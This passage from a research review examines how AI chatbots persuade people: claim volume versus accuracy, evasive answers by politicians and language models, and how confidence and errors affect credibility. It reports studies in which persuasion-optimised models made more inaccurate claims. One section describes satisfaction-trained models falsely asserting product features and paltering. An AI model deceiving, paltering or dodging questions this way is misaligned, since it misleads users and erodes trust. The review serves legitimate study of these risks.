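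The bigger problem is that the number of claims was not assigned. Conditions with more claims also had longer messages, and the conditions with the most claims used models that replied instantly. When the numbers of claims and words were analyzed together, claims had the stronger link to persuasion. That helps, but two quantities that rise together are hard to separate, and the analysis can't adjust for qualities that no one measured. The 44% from the 2025 study is probably a better guide to how much claims explain, because it draws on many more combinations of model, prompt and training.

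### Three ways that volume could persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues leave open why more claims are associated with more persuasion. Claims may add up, each giving the listener a little more reason to agree. The models gained 4.2 points between 12 and 37 claims, or about 0.17 per claim, compared with 0.30 in the 2025 study. If claims do add up, later ones in a long list may persuade less than earlier ones.

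Another possibility is that most claims have no effect on a particular listener, but a longer list is more likely to include one that matters to them. A tenant worried about eviction might ignore every figure on construction but change her mind because of one about evictions. Suppose each claim has an independent 5% chance of persuading the listener. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46% with 12 claims, and 1 − 0.95³⁷ = 85% with 37. If this explanation is right, some people should shift a lot and others not at all, even if the average shift looks modest.

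The weak results for personalization are some evidence against this account. If listeners differed greatly in which arguments persuaded them, a model given their opinions and background should have gained a lot by choosing the right ones, but it gained less than half a point. Perhaps models can't predict from a profile which fact will matter to someone, in which case a long list would still help because it is more likely to include that fact.

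The last possible explanation is that the number of claims itself acts as a cue. A reader who skims a 294-word reply may notice only that the chatbot seems to know a lot about rents, much as the teenage non-smoker in Petty and Cacioppo's example notices only that the advertisement lists twenty reasons. This is the only explanation that resembles a candidate projecting competence. A candidate who recites statistics in a debate can look well prepared to viewers who couldn't repeat any of them. In the other explanations, where the claims have a cumulative effect or a single claim persuades, the reader is responding to what the claims say. That is closer to ordinary argument, though the claims may be false.

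The evidence doesn't settle whether the number of claims persuades through their content or as a cue. Listeners said they had learned more from the models at full speed, but they might say so whether they had absorbed the facts or were merely impressed by them. The models' effects did not fade proportionally faster than those of human persuaders, which is weak evidence against the cue explanation, since attitudes based on cues are supposed to be less durable. A direct test would vary the number and the quality of the claims separately. If 37 weak claims persuaded almost as well as 37 strong ones, and better than 12 strong ones, most of the effect would come from the number itself.

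Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) offer some indirect evidence in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* that text can sound persuasive without being strongly argued. They staged 192 debates on government intervention, involving 13 computer science students and nine set-ups built on three language models. Software declared a winner when a debater conceded the opponent's opening claim or withdrew their own. Separately, 3,234 people compared excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker. All nine model set-ups ranked above every student in these comparisons, but they ranked much lower by debates won.

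The comparison has weaknesses. A model that has learned to be agreeable may lose the debate by conceding a point it could have defended, so its loss would not show that its arguments were bad. The readers judged how persuasive the excerpts were, but Robinson and colleagues did not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

### Accuracy

Most of the claims the models made in the 2025 study were reasonably accurate, with 81% scoring above 50 out of 100. But the most persuasive models and prompts tended to be less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was given the information prompt, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% for other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 56% and 70% in one experiment, and 72% and 82% in another. Post-training showed a similar trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy.

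| Comparison | Change in persuasive effect, in points | Change in share of accurate claims, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama models with the reward model, compared with without | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Llama models trained to imitate persuasive conversations, compared with untrained | +0.3 (not reliable) | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025, compared with August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training. It would be 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Such a chatbot would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average condition had 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That is roughly 16 accurate and 7 inaccurate claims, compared with 5 and 1.

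False claims don't seem to persuade better than true ones. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive after adjusting for the total number of claims. Telling one Llama model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive either, but this test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The most likely explanation for the trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy is that a model pushed to produce many facts runs short of accurate ones and includes more errors.

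Listeners did not notice the errors. In the 2026 study, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at just 0.05 with listeners' sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were linked as closely as accurate ones to a feeling of having learned a lot, and about as closely to attitude change. This is not surprising, since few people know the relevant figures on ten areas of policy, and nobody can look up 37 claims in 14 minutes. So a feeling of having learned something is no evidence that the chatbot was right.

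Checking the claims would help only partly. In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), David Rand, a senior researcher on the 2025 study, warns that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". A chatbot arguing for rent caps could list ten true facts about tenants who kept their homes but leave out the effect on new building, and a claim-by-claim check would find no errors.

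### Evidence against a general advantage

Earlier research found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between models and people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, with an uncertainty range of −0.05 to 0.09. Results varied widely across studies, with models more persuasive than people in some cases and less persuasive in others.

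The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all older than most of those that beat the debaters. Seven of the 12 comparisons also used a single written message. In that format, a model has no advantage in speed, because the human writer finishes before the reader begins, and little advantage in volume if both texts are short. If models persuade better than people by producing a lot of information during a conversation, we should expect a result near zero from those seven comparisons.

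Hölbling and colleagues found some support for this. In an analysis that considered the model, format and topic together, models performed 0.49 standard deviations worse relative to people in single messages than in conversations. But the analysis estimated six quantities from 12 data points, and format made no reliable difference when analysed on its own. Hackenburg and colleagues provide better evidence, having compared the formats directly. A 200-word message from GPT-4o shifted views by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it shifted them by 2.9 points more.

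The most direct challenge to the information prompt comes from *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, which tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 Americans. The first experiment used exactly the same information prompt as the 2025 study and found no overall benefit, and the second found the same with newer models. The table shows the second experiment's estimates of how many more people in a hundred took the chatbot's side than in the control group.

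| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

The gains for Claude and Grok are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. The drop for GPT is harder to dismiss, because GPT-4.1 was also less persuasive with the information prompt in the first experiment (12.7 compared with 17.1). Both experiments covered only two issues, the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants, whereas the 2025 study covered hundreds. Even so, they show that asking for more facts does not reliably make a model more persuasive.

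The researchers then had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Heavy use of named sources and numbers had no link to attitude change. Calls to action, such as suggesting that the listener sign a petition, had the strongest link. GPT-5 used these unusually often with the plain prompt, which may be why it did so well without the information prompt. But a chatbot is more likely to suggest a petition to someone who already seems to agree, so the calls to action may be a result of persuasion rather than a cause.

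These findings conflict with those from the slowed-down models less than they first appear to. The benchmark compared two prompts without limiting the models' length or speed, and even with the plain prompt the models wrote hundreds of words per conversation. GPT-5 may already have been making many claims, and the information prompt may mainly have replaced its other strategies with citations. The ratings can't show whether this happened, because they measure how prominent the sources and numbers were, and a reply can make many claims without citing sources. Counting the claims in the same 4,790 conversations would show whether GPT-5 became less persuasive while making more of them.

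## Evasive answers by candidates and by language models

A speaker can make many accurate claims about housing without answering a question about rents. Politicians have a reputation for this, and their advisers teach it. *Answers and Evasions* (Clayman, 2001) describes an interview in which a commercial break spared Al Gore an awkward question. During the break, an adviser told him, "Don't be afraid to turn their questions." If abortion came up, he should say he wanted to talk about the new direction he and Bill Clinton had planned for the country.

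Evasion helps a speaker sound certain. A candidate who doesn't know whether a rent cap will work would have to hedge or bluff to answer directly. Switching to a question with an easy answer lets the candidate sound sure without saying anything false. But this works only if listeners don't notice the switch, or don't mind it.

### Direct answers, partial answers and dodges

Suppose an interviewer asks a candidate, "Would your rent cap lower rents for people who move next year?" The table gives four possible answers.

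| Answer | Type |
|---|---|
| "No, it only covers people who stay in the same home." | Direct answer |
| "It would for people who move into older buildings." | Partial answer (leaves out newer buildings) |
| "I won't discuss details until we publish the plan." | Refusal |
| "I'm glad you asked. A family that stays in its flat will save £900 a year." | Dodge |

The last answer may be true, but it is a dodge because it answers a question about people who stay, as if the interviewer had asked that. *Evasion In Question-Answer Argumentation* (1998) distinguishes refusals from evasive answers by how visible they are. Someone who says "no comment" openly declines to answer, while someone who gives an evasive answer hides the fact that they haven't answered.

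The psychologist Peter Bull developed a widely used method for coding political interviews. *You’re Important, Jeremy, but Not That Important* (Waddle and Bull, 2020) explains that coders identify each request for information and then decide whether the politician supplied it. An explicit answer counts as a reply, and a response with none of the requested information counts as a non-reply. Intermediate replies include partial answers, implied answers and interrupted responses. The reply rate is the share of questions that receive an explicit reply.

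Bull and Kate Mayer also sorted non-replies by technique in a 1993 study. Their list has since grown to 43 techniques in Bull's *The analysis of political equivocation by British political leaders* (2025). One original category was attacking the interviewer, which Margaret Thatcher did in 13% of her evasive responses. Waddle and Bull later widened this category to include friendlier personal remarks. For example, when Jeremy Paxman asked Gordon Brown why people didn't seem to like him, Brown said, "You're such a nice guy Jeremy", and Paxman laughed.

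Politicians have replied to questions at similar rates across decades and in two countries. The figures for politicians below come from Waddle and Bull, and the last row comes from Bull's 2003 article "Slippery politicians?" in *The Psychologist*.

| Interviews | Reply rate |
|---|---|
| 17 with British politicians, 1984–87 | 39% |
| 33 with British politicians, 1987–92 | 46% |
| Japanese national politicians, 2012–13 | 41% |
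| 26 with British party leaders, 2015 and 2017 | 38% |
| Three with people who weren't politicians | 79% |

The three people in the last row were Princess Diana, Monica Lewinsky and Louise Woodward, a British au pair convicted of manslaughter. They presumably gave their interviews because they wanted to tell their side of the story, so their answers are a poor guide to how people in general answer hard questions.

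Reply rates can fall much lower when a rival asks the questions. Bull and Strawson, in *Can't answer?*, studied 23 sessions of Prime Minister's Questions and found that Theresa May replied to only 11% of questions from the opposition leader, Jeremy Corbyn. She mostly evaded them covertly, by ignoring or modifying the question or implying that she had already answered it. LSE's *The evasive communicative style of Theresa May* contrasts this with overt evasion, such as declining to answer.

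### Why speakers evade

The psychologist Janet Bavelas and her colleagues attribute evasion to the question, whereas critics often attribute it to a politician's character. In their equivocation theory, people evade when every direct answer would have bad consequences but they still have to respond. Bull's example in The Psychologist is a friend who asks whether you liked an awful present. "Yes" would be a lie and "no" would be hurtful, so you say how thoughtful it was.

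In the 1986 working paper *A Situational Explanation of Discourse*, Bavelas, Black and colleagues measure evasion on four scales: whether speakers give their own opinion, make their message clear, address the person who asked, and answer the question directly. They illustrate evasion with a 1984 debate in which Dan Rather asked Walter Mondale whether he favoured federal gun control. Mondale said he favoured controlling cheap, snub-nosed handguns, which answered a narrower question and avoided offending voters on either side.

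In one experiment, students imagined that they were members of parliament and wrote a telegram to a reporter who had asked which of two highway routes they preferred. Some were told that both routes had advantages and drawbacks and that their voters were evenly divided. Others were told that one route was clearly better and more popular. The students with divided voters wrote vague messages that didn't answer the question, even though they had time to choose their words. The experiment is good evidence that an awkward situation can lead people who aren't politicians to give evasive answers. However, some students may have been vague because the routes were evenly matched and they had no preference to report.

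Bavelas and colleagues then tested real politicians at the 1984 leadership convention of the Liberal Party of Canada. They asked delegates whether the party could win the next election under John Turner, the front-runner. Turner's supporters could simply say yes, but supporters of his rival, Jean Chrétien, had to either express doubt about their party or concede a point to Turner. Chrétien's supporters answered less directly and took 1.8 seconds to begin, compared with 0.75 seconds for Turner's.

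The researchers interviewed 38 delegates but analysed only six answers from each side, after discarding unsuitable interviews and matching the groups by sex and first language. The answer the judges scored as most evasive began "Ah no. I really don't", which is a very direct reply. The convention study is therefore more useful as an illustration of the theory than as a test of it.

Bull found more convincing evidence in the 2001 British general election, analysing six televised sessions in which party leaders took questions from both professional interviewers and members of the public. The leaders answered 47% of the interviewers' questions and 73% of the public's. Bull judged that any direct answer would have made the politician look bad for 58% of the interviewers' questions, compared with 19% of the public's. One such question was "Are you ashamed of British railways?", to which Tony Blair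 replied that he was "not proud" of their state.

If only the type of question affected whether the leaders replied, these figures would imply that they replied to about 86% of ordinary questions but only 19% of binds. Politicians would then be about as forthcoming as anyone else, except when a direct answer could hurt them. This estimate depends on a coder's judgment of which questions are binds, and an evasive answer may lead the coder to think a question was harder than it was.

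### Four experiments on noticing a dodge

Rogers and Norton (2011), in *The Artful Dodger*, tested when listeners notice that a speaker has answered the wrong question. Participants in their four studies watched or heard a mock debate in which the second speaker always gave the same answer about the cost of health care. The moderator had asked about health care, illegal drugs (a similar topic) or, in one study, the War on Terror (a distant topic). Afterwards, participants picked the moderator's question from four options, so a random guess had a 25% chance of being right.

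The table shows how many picked the correct question.

| Study | Asked about health care | Asked about drugs | Asked about terrorism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 333 people, video; no special instructions | 88% | 39% | not tested |
| 1: told to notice how much they liked the speakers | 78% | 25% | not tested |
| 2: 243 people, audio | 82% | 54% | 70% |
| 3: 275 people, video | 84% | 67% | not tested |
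| 4: 288 people, video; question not on screen | 85% | 39% | not tested |
| 4: question on screen during the answer | 95% | 88% | not tested |

In every study, people were less likely to remember the question when the speaker had dodged it by answering a similar one. Many instead remembered the question that the speaker had chosen to answer. In the first study, 40% of those who heard the question about drugs later said that the moderator had asked about health care. The answer was clearly about health care, since 94% of a separate group who read it at leisure matched it to that topic.

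Participants in the second study also rated how much they liked and trusted the speaker, and how honest and capable he seemed. On a scale from 1 to 6, he averaged 3.46 when he answered the question he was asked and 3.28 when he dodged the drugs question, a difference that could be due to chance. His average fell to 2.75 when he dodged the terrorism question. Among listeners who heard that dodge, those who remembered the question rated him much lower than those who didn't.

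In the third study, people rated the speaker lower when he answered a question haltingly than when he dodged one fluently. One group saw him answer the health care question in the usual words but with pauses, "um"s and "uh"s, and rated him 2.78. Those who saw him fluently dodge the drugs question rated him 3.24.

Rogers and Norton attribute these results to limited attention. Listeners assume that an answer will be relevant, so they don't usually check it against the question. They are busy judging whether they like and trust the speaker, which people do automatically when they meet someone new. An answer about health care is jarring enough for them to notice the mismatch when the question was about terrorism, but not when it was about drugs.

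Two results support this account. People without special instructions did about as badly as those told to judge how likable the speakers were, which suggests they were already judging likability. When the researchers told a third group to check whether the speakers answered their questions, 69% remembered the drugs question. But that group also knew they would be tested on the questions, so some may have memorised them.

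The studies measured whether listeners remembered the question, not whether they noticed a dodge. A listener might remember that the question was about drugs and still think an answer about health care was fair. In the second study, listeners who remembered the drugs question rated the speaker no lower than those who had forgotten it. In the third, two thirds remembered it, and the speaker's ratings were still not clearly lower. So similar dodges may go unpunished partly because listeners find them acceptable.

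The evidence for putting the question on the screen is limited. The text raised recall from 39% to 88%, but it would be surprising if people forgot a question they had just been looking at. The fourth study didn't test whether they thought worse of the speaker. Rogers and Norton add that television captions are often as vague as "the economy", which could even help a speaker who answers a different question on that subject.

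The size of the effect is uncertain too. The first and third studies used the same video of the drugs question, yet 39% of viewers remembered the question in one and 67% in the other. All four studies used one answer about health care, so another speaker or topic might produce a larger or smaller effect.

### Party loyalty and suspicion

Other experiments have found that dodging reduces trust. Fradera (2017), in *Politicians*, describes research in which David Clementson showed people an interview with an actor playing a politician of no stated party. In some versions the politician answered every question, and in others he avoided one by changing the subject or giving a terse "no comment". Both kinds of evasion made him seem less trustworthy to about 200 students and about 200 older adults.

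Strong Republicans were less likely than others to notice the refusal, but committed supporters of both parties were more likely than unaligned viewers to notice the change of subject. Fradera suggests that partisans may have learned to spot this technique by watching their opponents. People may also miss dodges by speakers they already trust. Clementson's further analysis suggested that influence runs both ways between trust and noticing dodges.

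The actor had no party, so this research couldn't test whether viewers excuse politicians from their own side. Another experiment, with 618 partisan voters, varied the politician's party. Voters thought a politician from the opposing party was more deceptive whether or not he dodged a question. When committed partisans accuse a politician of evasion, they may therefore be influenced more by party loyalty than by the answer.

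Candidates are also unreliable judges of evasion. Clementson examined US presidential debates from 1996 to 2012 and, according to Scientific American, found that candidates accused of dodging had gone off topic only about a third of the time. Even then, they always mentioned the topic of the question. This fits the idea that a successful dodge stays close to the subject.

Clementson and Xie (2020), in *Effects of partisan bias on perceptions of evasion*, draw on truth-default theory, which holds that people believe a speaker until something makes them suspicious. A reporter can make an audience suspicious by pressing a candidate for an answer. In a private chat with a language model, the user has to think to ask again, because nobody else is there to do it.

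### How a chatbot can avoid a question

A chatbot has several ways to avoid the question about people who move next year. A refusal ("I can't comment on political proposals") is frustrating, but it is clear enough that the user knows to look elsewhere.

A balanced non-answer lists what supporters and opponents of rent caps believe but omits what the evidence shows. Whether this is evasive depends on the question. The answer to "Should the city cap rents?" depends partly on values, and a developer may reasonably want a chatbot to set out both sides. "What happened to rents for new tenants in cities that capped rents?" is a factual question, so a list of opinions would avoid it. If the evidence is divided, saying so is a direct answer.

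A selective answer addresses the question but misleads by omission, like the earlier list of ten true facts in favour of rent caps. Researchers use the term "paltering" for misleading people with true statements.

A language model comes closest to a politician's dodge when it answers a related question instead of the one asked. For example, a chatbot asked about rent caps could explain in detail how they help people who stay in their homes, but never mention those who move. It might do this because it misread the question or learned the habit in training, rather than as a strategy, but the user still gets an incomplete answer. The omission may also be hard to spot in a long, well-organised reply.

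Post-training can pressure a chatbot to be evasive, much as candidates are pressured, though equivocation theory doesn't apply directly because a chatbot has no votes to lose. This can happen when developers reward replies that people like, because a firm answer to a divisive question may please half the raters and annoy the rest, while a vague answer annoys fewer of them.

### Vague wording and selective truth in models

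*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for its truth. The researchers used a language model to label paltering, unverified claims, empty rhetoric and "weasel words", meaning vague phrases such as "many experts say" that avoid a firm commitment.

On prompts about political opinions, weasel words were the most common of the four in all five models tested. They appeared in 36% of replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 83% from GPT-4o mini, with the other models in between. These models date from 2024, so the figures may not apply to the chatbots in use in late 2026.

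The figures also don't measure how often questions were answered, because a reply with a weasel word may still answer the question and a firm reply may answer a different one. "It could be argued" is also a fair description of many political opinions. People hardly agreed on what to label as bullshit. Their agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The labelling model matched the majority's view in 70% to 90% of cases, but the majority's view is a weak standard when people agree so little.

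The study's evidence on selective truth is stronger because part of it compares a model's answers with facts the researchers controlled. Liang and colleagues used an imaginary shop in which a customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as 5G, and only the AI assistant can see the product's details. They tested a small Llama 3 model before and after training that rewarded customers' immediate satisfaction. The table shows how often the assistant claimed the product had the feature.

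| What the assistant's information showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not known | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The training didn't seem to confuse the model about the facts. To check this, the researchers estimated the probability that the model internally assigned to a statement, then measured how closely its claims followed that probability. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between the two, so it is near 0 when claims track the probability and near 1 when they are unrelated to it. A habitual liar would also score near 0, because consistently saying the opposite of what one believes produces a strong negative correlation. The index rose by 0.285 after the training.

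The false claims in the table are misinformation rather than evasion, but paltering also increased, by 58%. Customers made worse purchases after conversations that contained paltering, and this link nearly doubled in strength after the training. Weasel words were weakly linked to bad purchases before the training and not reliably linked to them afterwards. Vague language may therefore be the most visible form of evasion but not the most damaging.

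Liang and colleagues found smaller changes when they tested the trained models on political prompts, where weasel words rose by about 10% and paltering by 4%. The training was also an extreme case because it rewarded the models for customers' satisfaction before the customers could discover what they had bought. A developer that also rewards accuracy might get a different result.

Other results suggest that conflicting demands make models more evasive, as equivocation theory predicts for people. When the researchers told models to serve both a user who wanted honest advice and an institution with its own interests, all four kinds of bullshit became more common. In a separate test, they added a left-wing or right-wing viewpoint to political prompts. Paltering by Llama 3.3 70B rose from 0% to 19% of replies, and empty rhetoric from 4% to 36%. A chatbot assigned a political side may therefore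 answer more like a party spokesperson, though these tests didn't measure whether its answers persuaded anyone.

### Would users notice a chatbot's dodge?

There seems to be no well-known replication of the Rogers and Norton experiments with a chatbot, and it is unclear whether their results would hold in a chat. Users type the question and can usually see it above the reply, much like the viewers who had the question on screen. They may also care more about the answer than about whether they like the speaker. But a 300-word reply can push the question out of view, and a voice assistant shows no text.

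Rogers and Norton were unsure how their results would apply to people who ask the questions. Someone who needs the answer has more reason to check it than a television viewer does, but taking part in a conversation uses up attention.

A chatbot version of the experiment would need a different measure, because users will normally remember what they typed. Researchers could have people ask whether a rent cap would lower rents for tenants who move, then show them one of four fixed replies: a fluent direct answer, a heavily hedged direct answer, a fluent answer about tenants who stay, or a fluent answer about mortgages. Users would then say whether the reply had answered their question, what it implied for someone moving next year, and how much they trusted the chatbot.

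The mechanism would apply to chatbots if users accepted the reply about people who stay as an answer almost as often as the direct reply, but rejected the reply about mortgages. Telling users to check for relevance, or displaying the question beside the reply, should then help them notice that the reply answers a different question. If they also trusted the fluent evasive reply more than the hedged direct one, the third study's result would apply to chatbots. But if most users noticed the evasion without prompting, inattention would not explain why chatbots' evasive answers go unchallenged.

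### Whether models can detect evasion

How well a language model recognises evasion in politicians' answers does not show how directly it answers questions itself. Most of the recent work by computer scientists is on recognition. In *SemEval-2026 Task 6*, Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) ran a competition that used 3,445 questions and answers from 287 interviews with four US presidents, from George W. Bush to Joe Biden. ChatGPT first split questions with several parts into single ones, and three trained annotators then labelled the answers under an expert's supervision.

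The labels have two levels, which *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) sets out as follows.

| Clarity | Type of answer |
|---|---|
| Clear reply | Explicit |
| Ambivalent | Implicit, general, partial, dodging or deflection |
| Clear non-reply | Declining to answer, claiming ignorance or asking for clarification |

*Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports that 59% of the presidents' answers in the training data were ambivalent, 31% were clear replies and 10% were clear non-replies. The ambivalent category includes implicit answers, which can give listeners all the information they need, so presidents may have evaded fewer than the 69% of questions that didn't get a clear reply.

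The competition scored systems by macro-F1. A category's F1 score combines the share of the system's labels that were correct with the share of true cases it found. Macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores across categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones. If 59% of answers are ambivalent, a system that labels every answer ambivalent will be right 59% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.25.

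The best competing system scored 0.89 on clarity, compared with 0.68 for the best earlier baseline. The winning system used a large language model to identify the type of answer, then derived the clarity from that type. *Prompt-Based Clarity Evaluation and Topic Detection in Political Question Answering* (2026) found that the much older ChatGPT-3.5 judged clarity correctly only 56% of the time, about as often as if it had called every answer ambivalent.

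Naming the exact type of evasion was much harder. The best system scored 0.68, no better than the baseline. Human annotators also had trouble with some of these distinctions, especially between general and implicit answers. Their disagreements make the scores less meaningful, although the competition allowed for them by accepting any label an annotator had chosen.

Thomas and colleagues warn against treating a system's label as stand-alone evidence about a politician. Their systems were given only transcripts of presidents speaking English, which leave out the pauses, gestures and expressions that help viewers judge an answer. *PolERo* (2026) has begun to extend this work beyond English with 3,574 labelled items from Romanian political speech.

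The same systems could label chatbots' answers, which would give something closer to a reply rate for models. They would first need testing on those answers, which are long and orderly and little like a president's. A system that compares an answer with its question can detect that the user asked about people who move and the chatbot discussed people who stay. It can't detect paltering in the same way, because a selective answer does address the question. To detect that, the system would need information about what the chatbot left out.

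## What happens when a confident speaker is shown to be wrong

A candidate who says that a cap will lower rents within a year risks being proved wrong, which a candidate who dodges the question about rents avoids. If rents rise, voters have a reason to believe the first candidate less, but whether they do depends largely on whether they find out. Experiments on witnesses, advisers and chatbots suggest that confident speakers lose credibility when listeners see their errors, but keep their influence when listeners can't check what they say.

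### Witnesses who make a mistake

Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues studied confident errors in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). Jarrett (2007) describes their two experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In the first, 48 students read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript about a campus theft. The key witness was either absolutely sure of the testimony or admitted uncertainty. In half the versions, the witness also made an error, saying the thief left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said.

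Students found the sure witness more credible than the uncertain one when the testimony contained no error, but less credible when it contained one. They were as likely to reach a guilty verdict when the prosecution witness was uncertain and made the error as when the witness was sure and made no error. Each version had only about 12 students, so these results are suggestive at best.

In the second experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident, one confidently and one hesitantly. At first, people found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, people found the hesitant witness more credible. The error had nothing to do with the accident, so people seem to have used it to judge how reliable each witness's confidence was.

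When a speaker who said "I'm certain" turns out to be wrong, listeners have reason to doubt everything else that speaker was certain about. They learn less from an error by someone who said "I think", because that person had already warned them that they might be wrong. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney came to a similar view in 2008, after two more experiments with opposing witnesses to a car accident. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom people believed, and witnesses needed to be well calibrated to seem credible.

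Judging calibration is harder than noticing a confident manner or a mistake, because the listener has to remember how sure the speaker was of each claim and compare that with whether the claim was right. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults and five- and six-year-olds considered speakers' confidence and accuracy, but only the adults thought less of speakers whose confidence didn't match their accuracy.

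### When checking is free, costly or impossible

The people judging these witnesses learned about the errors without having to look for them. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) varied how easily people could find out whether an adviser was right. Participants guessed people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, then read an adviser's estimate and could revise their own. The researchers told them the adviser had seen a full-length photograph. More accurate answers gave participants a better chance of winning $100.

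The advisers were fictional, so Sah and colleagues could set their confidence and accuracy separately. Confident advisers claimed to be 95% sure on average, and cautious ones 30%. Accurate advisers named the correct ten-pound range for each of the first five photographs, while inaccurate advisers were two to four ranges off every time.

In the first study, 184 people learned the correct weight after each of those five photographs. They rated a confident adviser as more credible than a less confident one when the advice was accurate (4.00 compared with 3.67 on a five-point scale), but less credible when it was inaccurate (2.23 compared with 2.84). This matches the results with witnesses.

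Overconfident advisers suffered extra damage to their reputation, but no clear extra loss of influence. Sah and colleagues measured influence as the distance participants moved from their first guess, divided by the distance between that guess and the advice. Someone who guesses 150 pounds, reads an estimate of 170 and settles on 164 has moved 14 of a possible 20 pounds, a score of 0.70. Accurate advisers averaged 0.84 and inaccurate ones 0.54, but confidence made no reliable difference for either group.

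The second study randomly assigned 377 people to receive free feedback on the adviser's accuracy, no feedback, or the option to buy feedback on each photograph for one lottery ticket. The table shows the advisers' average influence.

| Feedback on accuracy | Confident adviser | Cautious adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 (difference could be chance) |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| One lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |

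Without feedback, people followed inaccurate advisers as closely as accurate ones. They were a little more careful in their ratings, giving a confident, accurate adviser 3.54 for credibility, compared with 4.41 when they had feedback. That adviser had about the same influence either way.

The option to buy feedback most resembles ordinary life, where people can check a claim if they take the trouble. Of the people with a confident adviser, 35% ever bought feedback, compared with 53% of those with a cautious one. Confidence discouraged the checking that could have exposed an overconfident adviser. Confident advisers had about twice the influence of cautious ones among people who never bought feedback (0.83 compared with 0.42), but confidence made no difference to influence among those who did. However, people who choose to check may differ from others in many ways.

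The participants' behaviour was not obviously foolish, since the confidence heuristic works well when advisers are calibrated. Feedback also cost a lottery ticket, half the most anyone could earn from a photograph, and arrived too late to help with that photograph.

### Why politicians' forecasts are hard to score

These experiments didn't test politicians, but politicians usually work under conditions closer to those in the second and third rows of the table than those in the first. Sah and colleagues point out that candidates' predictions are often too vague, depend on too many conditions and take too long to come true. "Rents will fall within a year" is easier to check than most because it gives a direction and a deadline. Even so, a voter would need to know which rents count, whether the city passed the cap as promised, and what would have happened without it. If rents rise by 2%, the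 candidate can say that they would otherwise have risen by 6%.

It is hard to judge a speaker's calibration from a few results, even clear ones. Suppose a politician always sounds 90% sure but is right only 70% of the time. The chance that three independent forecasts all come true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, so about one in three such politicians would have a perfect record. A single failure wouldn't prove overconfidence either, because even well-calibrated speakers are sometimes wrong.

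This may help explain why the students in Price and Stone's experiments still preferred an overconfident stock adviser after seeing how the stocks performed. Sah and colleagues note that both advisers had predicted the same direction for every stock, so the overconfident one never made a mistake that the other avoided. Students could have noticed the overconfidence only by comparing the stated probabilities with the results of many forecasts.

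Scoring forecasts would not necessarily make experts honest. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) analyse an expert who wants to seem well informed and whose audience later compares the forecast with the outcome. They find that the expert typically still has a reason to misreport private information.

For example, suppose everyone believes there is an 80% chance that rents will fall. An adviser then sees private evidence that they will rise, and such evidence is right 60% of the time. To the adviser, the chance that rents will fall is now (0.8 × 0.4) ÷ (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6), or about 73%. An adviser who only wants to make the right call should still predict a fall and keep quiet about the evidence, even though the public would benefit from hearing it.

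The prospect of losing credibility can also restrain speakers before they make a mistake. *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) reports an experiment in which leaders had private information about an investment that was often better for them than for their followers. Leaders sometimes refrained from recommending potentially profitable investments in order to protect their credibility. Politicians have less reason for such restraint if voters are unlikely to connect their advice with its result.

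### Chatbots with a record of errors

A chatbot can build a track record with a single user over many conversations. Jones and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether people take that record into account. Participants answered 30 questions, rated their confidence in each answer, and then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. They could change their answer after each conversation.

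The adviser established its record in the first four conversations by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth question, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how many participants switched to the adviser's answer on that question when the adviser was the language model GPT-4.5.

| Experiment | Participant's view on the fifth question | Correct answers shown after each conversation? | Model had always been right | Model had always been wrong |
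|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

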